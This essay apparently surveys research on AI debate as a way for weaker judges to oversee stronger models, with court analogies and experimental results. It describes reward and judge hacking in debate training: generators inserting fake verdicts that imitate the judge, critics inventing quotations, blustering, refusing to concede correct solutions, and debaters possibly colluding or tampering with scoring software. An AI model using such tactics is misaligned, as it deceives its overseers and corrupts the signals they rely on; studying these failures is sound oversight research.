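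An AI debate can also have evenly matched sides. In Philadelphia, a murder defendant's sentence depended partly on which lawyer he got, but the designers of an AI debate can use two copies of the same model. If speaking first is an advantage, they can hold each debate twice and swap the order.

Two copies of one model usually know the same things, so it is hard for either to hide evidence from the other. But neither has much reason to look for more. Dewatripont and Tirole argued for using advocates because two people would search for different evidence, whereas AI debaters mostly earn their reward by finding flaws in the material they already have. This may change if designers let the debaters search for documents or run tests.

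Copies are also likely to share mistakes. If a model has learned something false about medicine, neither copy will challenge it, while the patient's expert and the doctor's expert may have trained at different hospitals. Using copies gives up some independent knowledge to make the two sides equally strong.

Irving and colleagues even suggest letting each debater see the other's internal calculations, though no court would let a lawyer read the other side's private notes. With that access, a debater would easily discover its opponent's deliberate lies, but it would still have to convince the judge.

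Courts and AI debates also treat weak points differently. A patient can win her case even if one of her five witnesses is mistaken, because the court weighs all the evidence together. In an AI debate, a debater can win by refuting a single statement, so a short debate can settle a large question. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will find this unnatural and will still believe a moving argument after the opponent has shown that another one is misleading. When a case consists of many weak clues, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each, so that the opponent can attack a clue only if the debater has overstated it.

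A trial is expensive and usually happens once, but designers can repeat an AI debate hundreds of times, which makes methods like Li and colleagues' random checks practical. Human judges can't watch every debate, so Irving and colleagues propose training another model to predict what the judges would decide. Any blind spot in that model, whether or not it came from the judges, will affect every debate it decides.

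AI debaters can also be cross-examined in a way that human witnesses can't, because software can be copied. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. Their solution is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't adjust its answers to fit.

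Collusion is a danger both in court and in AI debate. Two companies that use the same faulty battery may both keep quiet about it in court. In a strictly zero-sum debate between AI systems, no such bargain can raise both sides' rewards, so the danger comes from anything that stops the debate from being zero-sum. If designers rewarded both systems for seeming honest, the two could tell matching lies. A sufficiently capable system might also tamper with the software so that both debaters scored a win every time.

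The debaters might stop checking each other even without colluding. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training each system against a range of its earlier versions can sometimes prevent this.

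## Does a weaker judge decide better after hearing two AI systems argue?

The mathematical results about AI debate assume that both sides argue as well as possible. An easier test is to take people or AI models as they are, tell them to argue, and count how often a judge reaches the right answer. The debaters in the experiments below had not learned from earlier verdicts how to win, so the results show how debate affects a judge's accuracy today but are weaker evidence of what would happen after long training.

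### A story the judge hasn't read

Many of the early experiments used hard questions about short stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people who lacked full access to the story, according to Carro and colleagues.

Michael and colleagues, who hid the story from the judge, got better results with longer debates and practised debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, though each extra round slightly lowered their score. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where the expert had no opponent. The debaters needed to reveal only about 3.5% of the story.

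The judges' mistakes had different causes in the two formats. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater who had read the story could have quoted it. In 46% of the debates where the judge chose wrongly, the honest debater had missed a useful argument or piece of evidence, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

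When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it was a consultant arguing for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Relying on a single adviser is fairly safe if it is bad at deception, but later models may be better at it.

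In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the judge again could not see the story. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Human judges were right up to 88% of the time, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

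*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone. Part of the benefit in the story experiments probably came from the debaters finding the right passages for the judge, which doesn't help when the judge can already see everything.

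### Better than what?

How effective debate looks depends heavily on what experimenters compare it with. Suppose a model answers 75% of a set of questions correctly, a judge working alone answers 65% correctly, and a judge who has heard a debate answers 70% correctly. Suppose also that the judge believes any adviser who has no opponent.

| What the judge does without a debate | Judge's accuracy | Apparent effect of debate |
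|---|---|---|
| Hears an adviser whom the experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time | 50% | 20 points better |
| Answers alone | 65% | 5 points better |
| Hears an adviser who gives its own answer | 75% | 5 points worse |

The debate is the same in every row. Researchers call the last arrangement open consultancy, because the adviser is free to choose its answer.

Michael and colleagues assigned wrong answers on purpose, to represent the worst case of what can happen when a model trained on human approval learns to sound right when it is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that somebody deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy. In ordinary use the model is usually right more than half the time, so open consultancy is the better description.

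But a lone adviser can do a lot of damage when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models talked to people who had already given an answer and said how sure they were. When people were unsure, the models persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. Only people who were already confident of the truth were relatively hard to mislead.

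Comparing debate with assigned consultancy is therefore right if the adviser may be deceptive, but it overstates the benefit of debate if the adviser is probably mostly honest. If the judge would have done just as well alone, neither debate nor consultancy helped.

Experimenters can assign the debaters' answers or let one debater choose. In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, one debater picks its own answer and the other must oppose it. In open consultancy, a single adviser picks an answer and argues for it unopposed. Kenton and colleagues found that a weak judge was less likely to endorse a wrong pick in open debate than in open consultancy, so an opponent can still be useful when the adviser is trying to be right.

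### Judges who already have an opinion

People have strong views about many important questions, whereas they have none about a story they haven't read. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States through an online survey platform, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. Each person judged several fact-checked claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o supplied the arguments and could cite sources. When it acted as a lone consultant, it again argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

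| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges but could be due to chance for sceptical ones. This difference arose mostly because consultancy made the mainstream judges worse. When a consultant wrongly contradicted judges who had started with the right answer, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept that answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptical judges. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts also distrust a lone AI adviser.

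Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, worse than if they had always said 50%, and 0.231 after debate.

The two groups were about equally accurate before hearing any arguments, which suggests that holding a mainstream view of the pandemic did little to help people judge these particular claims. The experiment shows that debate can work on a subject where people feel strongly, but it provides less evidence that debate can correct someone's false belief.

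Carro and colleagues tested that more directly. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about and arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably give the wrong answer to a question about 1970s policy on them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, taking three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. Altogether, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment.

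The judge's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a lone consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but there are reasons to interpret it cautiously.

- A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so 57.6% is still a poor result.
- The debate group happened to start below 50%. If some of these people were guessing, a second guess would have moved the group back towards 50% without any debate.
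- The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. A difference of nine points in final accuracy between groups of that size is well within the range of chance.

The judges' confidence did, however, help predict whether they were right. Of the people who saw a debate on the question they were answering, including those who then discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who said they were at least 75% confident. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and review the other questions more closely.

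### Should several judges vote?

The best human results in Carro and colleagues' experiments came from combining judges' answers. Under a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which makes sense if confident judges are right more often. These figures come from regrouping answers from other parts of the study, so a new experiment would be a useful check.

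Discussing the debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

The results for AI judges were much less encouraging. The table shows six judges that answered each question before and after reading a debate and were not told what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
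| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, are statistically significant. Most of these judges had probably been trained on the relevant facts already, so the arguments gave them little new information. Gemma also started with a fair amount of knowledge, and after hearing both sides it did no better than chance.

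Carro and colleagues also told some AI judges to hold a false belief. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in this role from 13% to 8%, whereas a lone consultant raised it from 11% to 21%. Claude seems to have used the debate to find arguments for the belief it was assigned. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions asked the judge to stay in character but also to change its mind if it heard strong reasons, so these results may partly measure how a model handles conflicting instructions.

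In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged debates *better* when given a human persona with an age, politics and views about COVID-19. It was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% without a persona. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o, so it wasn't a weaker judge in the ordinary sense. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models knew.

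AI judges have beliefs from training even when nobody assigns them a position. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues asked models to rate how persuasive arguments were. A bare assertion that matched a model's trained beliefs scored higher than a well-made argument against them, even when the model was told to judge only the rhetoric. This bias protects a judge from clever falsehoods when its beliefs are true, but the better-argued side may lose when those beliefs are false.

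Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three copies that could disagree, a lone dissenter switched to the majority's answer 25.8% of the time when the dissenter was right, but only 17.7% of the time when it was wrong.

Mixed panels did better. When seven judges used different models and personas, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues varied the models and personas together, so it isn't clear which mattered.

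### A critic who is free to agree

A judge may have all the relevant material and still be unable to work out the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this situation with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. The same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers could check the verdicts by running the program or looking at the answer key.

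They compared this with open consultancy, so the proposer never had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen. Their main measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. A judge that accepted every solution from one of the stronger models would be right 60.8% of the time, but would score only 0.378 because it never caught a mistake. One point in the table is 0.01.

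| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (may be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (may be chance) |

The first Qwen result fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. This matters if developers plan to use the verdicts as rewards, because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

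Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. It wasn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since that was true of every model they tested.

A good critic might give an input on which the program fails. Working through that one input is much easier for the judge than checking the whole program. In the successful pairings, the judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of cases when it heard only the proposer, but in only 16% to 31% when it also heard a critic. Instead, it mostly summarised the critic's view as if it were a witness statement.

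These two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings. The successful pairings also used the more capable models, so the experiment can't show whether checking matters separately from general ability.

A single critique worked as well as a full exchange. In 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who read all the rebuttals. On the code problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't help judges as much, so the benefit came from the criticism and not simply from having more to read. Rebuttal may be more valuable when the critic has a reason to mislead.

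### Is the judge checking or just following?

An updated account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, weakens part of this explanation. It adds mathematics problems and reports gains on five of eight combinations of task and models. But in the successful Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because critics make more mistakes on hard problems. Elasky and colleagues still think the judge is probably often just accepting the critic's view without checking it.

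If so, they could skip the judge and use the critic's verdict. A judge who follows a good critic will get good results, but will also follow a dishonest one.

One reader of the update objected that the arrangement wasn't adversarial debate and was closer to a grader with extra help. This seems right, because the critic had no side to defend and could agree with the proposer. It was more like an expert appointed by a German court than an opposing lawyer. The experiment shows that a second opinion can be valuable, but it doesn't show that rivalry brings out the truth.

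The same reader worried that macro-F1 favoured debate, since consultancy makes judges accept too many solutions. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures. The gains from debate were smaller on this measure, at about 11 points on the logic puzzles, 7.6 on code for the successful Qwen pairing, and 2.5 and 5.0 for the two pairings that improved on mathematics.

The last of these results depends heavily on the choice of baseline. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposer's solution, with no speeches, 0.682 after a consultancy, and 0.746 after a debate. Hearing the proposer defend its solution lowered the judge's score, and adding the critic only brought it back to about where it had been.

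### Does the better case win, or the better advocate?

Debate may reward the side that argues better, even though it is meant to reward the side with the truth. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the advocate affects the outcome of simulated legal cases. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models of different ability wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of various models acted as judge.

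The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so an advocate who made no difference would win half its cases. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

If an advocate wins 90% of the time whichever side it takes, the case itself has little effect on the outcome. Swapping the two advocates would cut a party's chance of winning from 90% to 10%. In Philadelphia, a defendant's chance of a life sentence also depended on which lawyer he got, but much less strongly.

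These cases had no agreed right answer, so the results measure how persuadable the judges were, not how accurate. A judge should be persuadable to some extent, because a better advocate may notice a point that the judge would have missed. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having a model argue against a copy of itself and giving only one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin. The content of the arguments therefore made some difference, but it is unclear how much of the rest was due to style.

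The result is consistent with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate judges. In their debates, both sides became more persuasive together, and the honest side had a story to quote from. Suttle and Lillis instead paired unequal advocates on questions that no quotation could settle. Designers of AI debate usually propose using two copies of the same model, which removes the difference in ability but doesn't guarantee that the true answer is as easy to argue for as the false one.

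A judge that is hard to persuade isn't necessarily a good judge. The least persuadable judge in the study was GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, a small and cheap model. Reversing the order of the arguments changed its decision in 58% of cases. It also changed its decision 82% of the time when it saw an argument for only one side. It had looked independent because it couldn't tell which of two arguments was better. Even the steadiest judges reversed 11% of their decisions when the order changed.

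Hearing two sides does seem to protect a judge from a different weakness, the tendency of AI models to agree with whoever is talking to them, because there is no single user to please. Claude Sonnet 4.5, allowed to reason at length, changed its decision 11% of the time when it read a fresh prompt containing only the opposing argument. It changed its decision 55% of the time when the researchers showed it what it had decided earlier and had a user argue against that decision.

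### Missing facts and missing skill

The judge in the story experiments could understand the decisive passage but hadn't seen it. This is the easier problem for debate to solve because either debater can quote the passage, the software shows that the quotation is genuine, and the judge needs only ordinary reading ability to use it.

Carro and colleagues' human judges also lacked facts, but the debaters had no special source to quote, so the judges had to decide whom to believe. That may be why they scored so close to 50%. Checkable evidence seems to matter at least as much as having an opponent.

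An unskilled judge can see the evidence but can't work out what it means. Debate then helps only if it turns the hard question into one the judge can answer. An input that made the code fail did this for the better judges of code, but some of the smaller models made elementary arithmetic mistakes even when they tried to check. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. Debate could also lower accuracy when the judge and debaters were the same model, since the debaters' arguments then gave the judge little new information.

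The useful range therefore lies somewhere between these extremes, and it probably differs from task to task. Human judges are harder to place in that range, because they may be much weaker than a model at programming but better at noticing that an argument has changed the subject. None of these studies varied the judge's knowledge and skill separately while keeping the debates the same.

Elasky and colleagues suggest testing this kind of judge on questions with known answers before anyone relies on it. The test would measure whether the critic is more accurate than the judge alone, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Suttle and Lillis's results suggest a second test, reversing the order of the arguments to see how often the verdict changes.

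## What happens when AI systems are trained to win the argument?

AI systems trained on a judge's verdicts argue thousands of times, and each verdict makes the winning tactics more likely and the losing ones less likely. A judge who does well with untrained debaters may therefore do badly once they have adapted. Elasky and colleagues likewise say of their own results that better verdicts don't guarantee that a model trained on them would improve.

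The main danger is judge hacking, a form of reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model in training raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

### How a judge's habit becomes a winning tactic

Suppose a judge accepts 20% of ordinary wrong solutions, but 90% of wrong solutions that include a claim that an expert has checked them. If only one wrong solution in 100 includes this claim, the judge accepts about 21% of wrong solutions overall, and hardly anybody would notice the weakness.

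Now suppose each round of training changes how often the model makes the claim in proportion to the reward it brings. A wrong solution with the claim earns 4.5 times as much reward as one without it, so odds of 1 to 99 become 4.5 to 99 after one round and about 19 to 1 after five. The claim then appears in 95% of wrong solutions. Although the judge hasn't changed, it now accepts 86% of all wrong solutions.

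Purely random errors slow the training down but leave no trick to learn.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the general problem as a model moving beyond the cases its evaluator can judge reliably. Developers can keep updating the evaluator during training, but the model and evaluator may then settle into a less obvious form of reward hacking. AI debate instead adds an opponent that is rewarded for exposing the model's tricks. But the opponent also trains on the judge's verdicts, so it may learn its own ways to fool the judge.

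### An early success with short stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a small model to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Two copies argued for assigned answers, one right and one wrong, and each copy's reward was the judge's confidence in its answer. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although nobody rewarded the debaters for helping the judge. Models trained to argue without an opponent, called consultants, became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

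The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the consultants became repetitive. The debaters who did best with the original judge also did best with a different one. This was much less true of the consultants, who had probably learned some quirks of the judge they trained on.

Rebuttal seems to have mattered little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Because Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers the models argued for, their experiment couldn't show whether training makes a model better at finding the right answer itself.

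### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind and published the results in August. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward.)

One Gemini model played both generator and critic. The generator wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, and the critic read the solution and argued against it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the final answer was right. The researchers froze the judge, so it never learned from the debates. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The generator began slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

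The judge considered each case eight times. The generator's reward was the fraction of those times the judge sided with it, and the critic's reward was one minus that fraction. If the judge sided with the generator six times, the generator received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

The problems resembled those in a difficult American school competition and had known answers. The researchers used these answers to measure accuracy but never showed them to the debaters or the judge. For comparison, they also trained one model on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another directly on the true answers as a rough upper limit.

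| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Relying on the judge alone lowered the result from 77.3% to 72.6%, a drop of 4.7 percentage points. Adding the critic raised it to 74.7%, recovering 2.1 points, or about 45% of the gap.

That percentage is uncertain because only one training run used the true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

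### Why stable accuracy matters more than two points

Without a critic, the generator's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while its reward kept rising. A developer who could see only the reward would have kept training and ended up with a worse model. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so training for too long did little damage. This is the more useful result because developers most need an AI judge on tasks with no answer key, such as open-ended research, where they can't see when accuracy peaks.

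Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are no better than guesses. Let a be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, b the wrong ones it accepts, c the right ones it rejects and d the wrong ones it rejects. The coefficient is

(a × d − b × c) / √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.61 and the generator's average reward is 0.72. If the judge later accepts 68 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.95 but the coefficient falls to 0.15. The generator looks much more successful, but its reward is now a poor indicator of whether a solution is right.

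Something like this happened when the generator trained without a critic. It began to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic. It did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60% of the way through. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the generator didn't develop these habits, and the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. The generator still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the critic helped. One possibility is that a critic can easily point out a fake verdict. Another is that training was slower, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the generator. Slower training would delay reward hacking, but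 it wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak.

When the researchers merely showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the model learned to hack the judge faster.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on only a fifth of the problems. Its skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics. The researchers suggest that the judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trick that a model learns on a few problems could work on all the others.

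These results come from problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions, which they have not yet tested.

### A critic who wins too often

The experiment worked only because the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every case, because the judge was biased towards longer text. The generator's accuracy then collapsed.

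A generator learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. If the critic wins either way, both rewards are close to zero, so training does little to favor right solutions.

The researchers tried limiting critiques to 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit, and got similar accuracy with all three. The critic could still think privately at any length. But it may be unable to explain a subtle error in 150 words, so the judge may miss a flaw that a longer critique would have made clear. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the debaters in some way.

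One set of instructions called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because conceding lost it the reward. It behaved just like a critic told to find the strongest case against the solution. Sometimes it pointed out steps the generator really had skipped, and sometimes it quibbled about the wording of the problem.

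Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, compares the ideal critic to "a highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the solution is right. (The opposing lawyer in a civil trial may be a closer match, since the critic attacks a case rather than defending a client.) They accept that the critic may lie, because developers will discard the critiques after training and keep only the generator's first answer.

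Lies are a more serious problem in court than in AI training. A patient can lose her case because of a lie, whereas a wrong verdict in training does little harm if right solutions are still rewarded more on average.

The critic was disappointing even by this standard. It used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge must reject the solution because of some catastrophic flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think it also benefited from going second, since it could adapt its attack to the solution, while the generator had to prepare for any attack.

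Letting the generator answer the critique made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the judge was weaker. To weaken the judge, the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. When the generator could reply, its accuracy nearly matched what it had achieved with the normal judge and no reply. Similarly, in Fluet and Lanzi's model of a trial, redirect examination repairs some of the damage from misleading questions.

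The judge also limited what a truthful critic could achieve. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

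### Higher accuracy from worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the generator's accuracy rose but the judge's verdicts got worse, as Kenton and colleagues note in comparing the two studies. The critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a version with two critiques, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

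The generator's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because the generator only needs right solutions to be accepted more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of its solutions are right. At first the judge accepts 90% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, so 86% of its verdicts are correct. Later it accepts only 40% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, so 50% of its verdicts are correct. But a right solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the generator keeps improving. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, the critic presumably won so consistently that right solutions were accepted hardly more often than wrong ones.

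The two studies differ in several ways that might explain the rest of the disagreement.

- **Starting skill.** The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of their easier problems, so they restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. When nearly all solutions are right, an honest critic nearly always loses, and learning to mislead the judge is the only way to win often. In the DeepMind experiment, about a third of the solutions were wrong at the start, so a critic could win many cases by finding real errors.
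- **Room to write.** Wells and colleagues let each turn run to 768 tokens (words or parts of words), which is perhaps 550 words. The DeepMind critic had at most 150, and without that limit it behaved much like theirs.
- **The models.** The DeepMind debaters were more capable, and so probably was the judge. A stronger judge slowed the critic's tricks in Wells and colleagues' experiment but didn't stop them.

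Nobody has varied starting skill and room to write one at a time, and Wells and colleagues' main results come from a single set of runs. The two effects are hard to separate on this evidence because both factors change how much a critic gains from bluster.

Debate training may not work at all on very small models. Guan and Hou report in *When Debate Fails* (2026) that prover-estimator debate failed with models of about a billion parameters, which is weak evidence about larger ones.

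### Does the critic need training too?

Training is expensive, so in 2026 Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection instead. They had a model write many solutions to each question and selected the ones the judge scored highest. This doesn't change the model, but it can still favor tricks. If 5 of 50 solutions contain a trick that earns the highest scores, the best of ten random draws with replacement will contain it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

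The experiment used 28 questions involving programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, selecting for the judge's approval alone raised the judge's scores and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect and also reduced judge hacking on the proofs. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

However, selecting the most effective critiques did not measurably improve accuracy over using ordinary ones. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on both sides getting better at arguing. Gould and colleagues call the result inconclusive because their estimates became noisier as they selected more strongly, and their questions may have been too easy to need a better critic.

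Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. Both findings could be right. Best-of-N chooses among solutions to one question at a time, so a model can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. In long training it can, so an ordinary critic that never changes might be good enough at first but fail once the generator learns to get past it.

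## Which court rules are worth using in AI evaluation?

Courts restrict what lawyers may show a jury, much as the DeepMind researchers restricted how much their critic could write. Courts also have rules about who must prove what, what each side must hand over, and how lying is punished. A rule's long history in court is a reason to try it in AI evaluation, but weak evidence that it will work there, because AI judges have different weaknesses from jurors. However, software can enforce some duties that courts find very hard to enforce.

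### Keeping misleading evidence out

Under the American Federal Rules of Evidence, a court normally admits any relevant evidence, meaning anything that makes a disputed fact even slightly more or less probable. Most of the rules are exceptions to this, such as Rule 403, which lets a judge keep relevant evidence from the jury if the danger of misleading or prejudicing them substantially outweighs its value.

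A perfect reasoner wouldn't need a judge to exclude weak evidence, because she could give it little weight. Suppose careless doctors are 1.2 times as likely as careful ones to have been sued before. Starting from even odds, an earlier lawsuit should raise the probability of carelessness to about 55%. A jury that treats the lawsuit as five times as likely for a careless doctor will arrive at 83%. If the judge excludes the lawsuit, the jury stays at 50%, much closer to the correct 55%.

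Designers of AI debate could train debaters to avoid certain arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees them. One objection to copying courts' evidence rules is that some have aims besides truth. A court usually won't make a lawyer reveal what a client said in confidence, even if that would settle the case, so that clients can speak freely to their lawyers. But such privileges are a small part of evidence law, and courts interpret them narrowly. A more serious objection is that the people who wrote the rules may have been wrong about what misleads jurors, which is a reason to copy the general approach of excluding misleading arguments but make a new list of what to exclude for AI judges.

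Experiments can show which court rules are worth using. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) padded answers with harmless generic text. By their measure, the padding biased every judge, and it biased the smallest about four times as much as the better ones. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four families of open models reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the two answers were swapped, so an AI judge should see every pair in both orders.

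The DeepMind word limit is the best-tested rule of this kind. Removing bold type or fake verdicts would be similarly mechanical. A mediator that decides which arguments are unfair would have its own blind spots, and seems to be untested in AI debate.

### Who has to prove what, and how firmly?

An AI evaluation, like a court, needs a burden of proof for answers that the judge can neither confirm nor refute. Li and colleagues' rules put the burden on whoever offers an argument, but their result is mathematical. Judges in most experiments have picked the likelier answer, so the experiments provide little evidence of how a stated burden would change verdicts.

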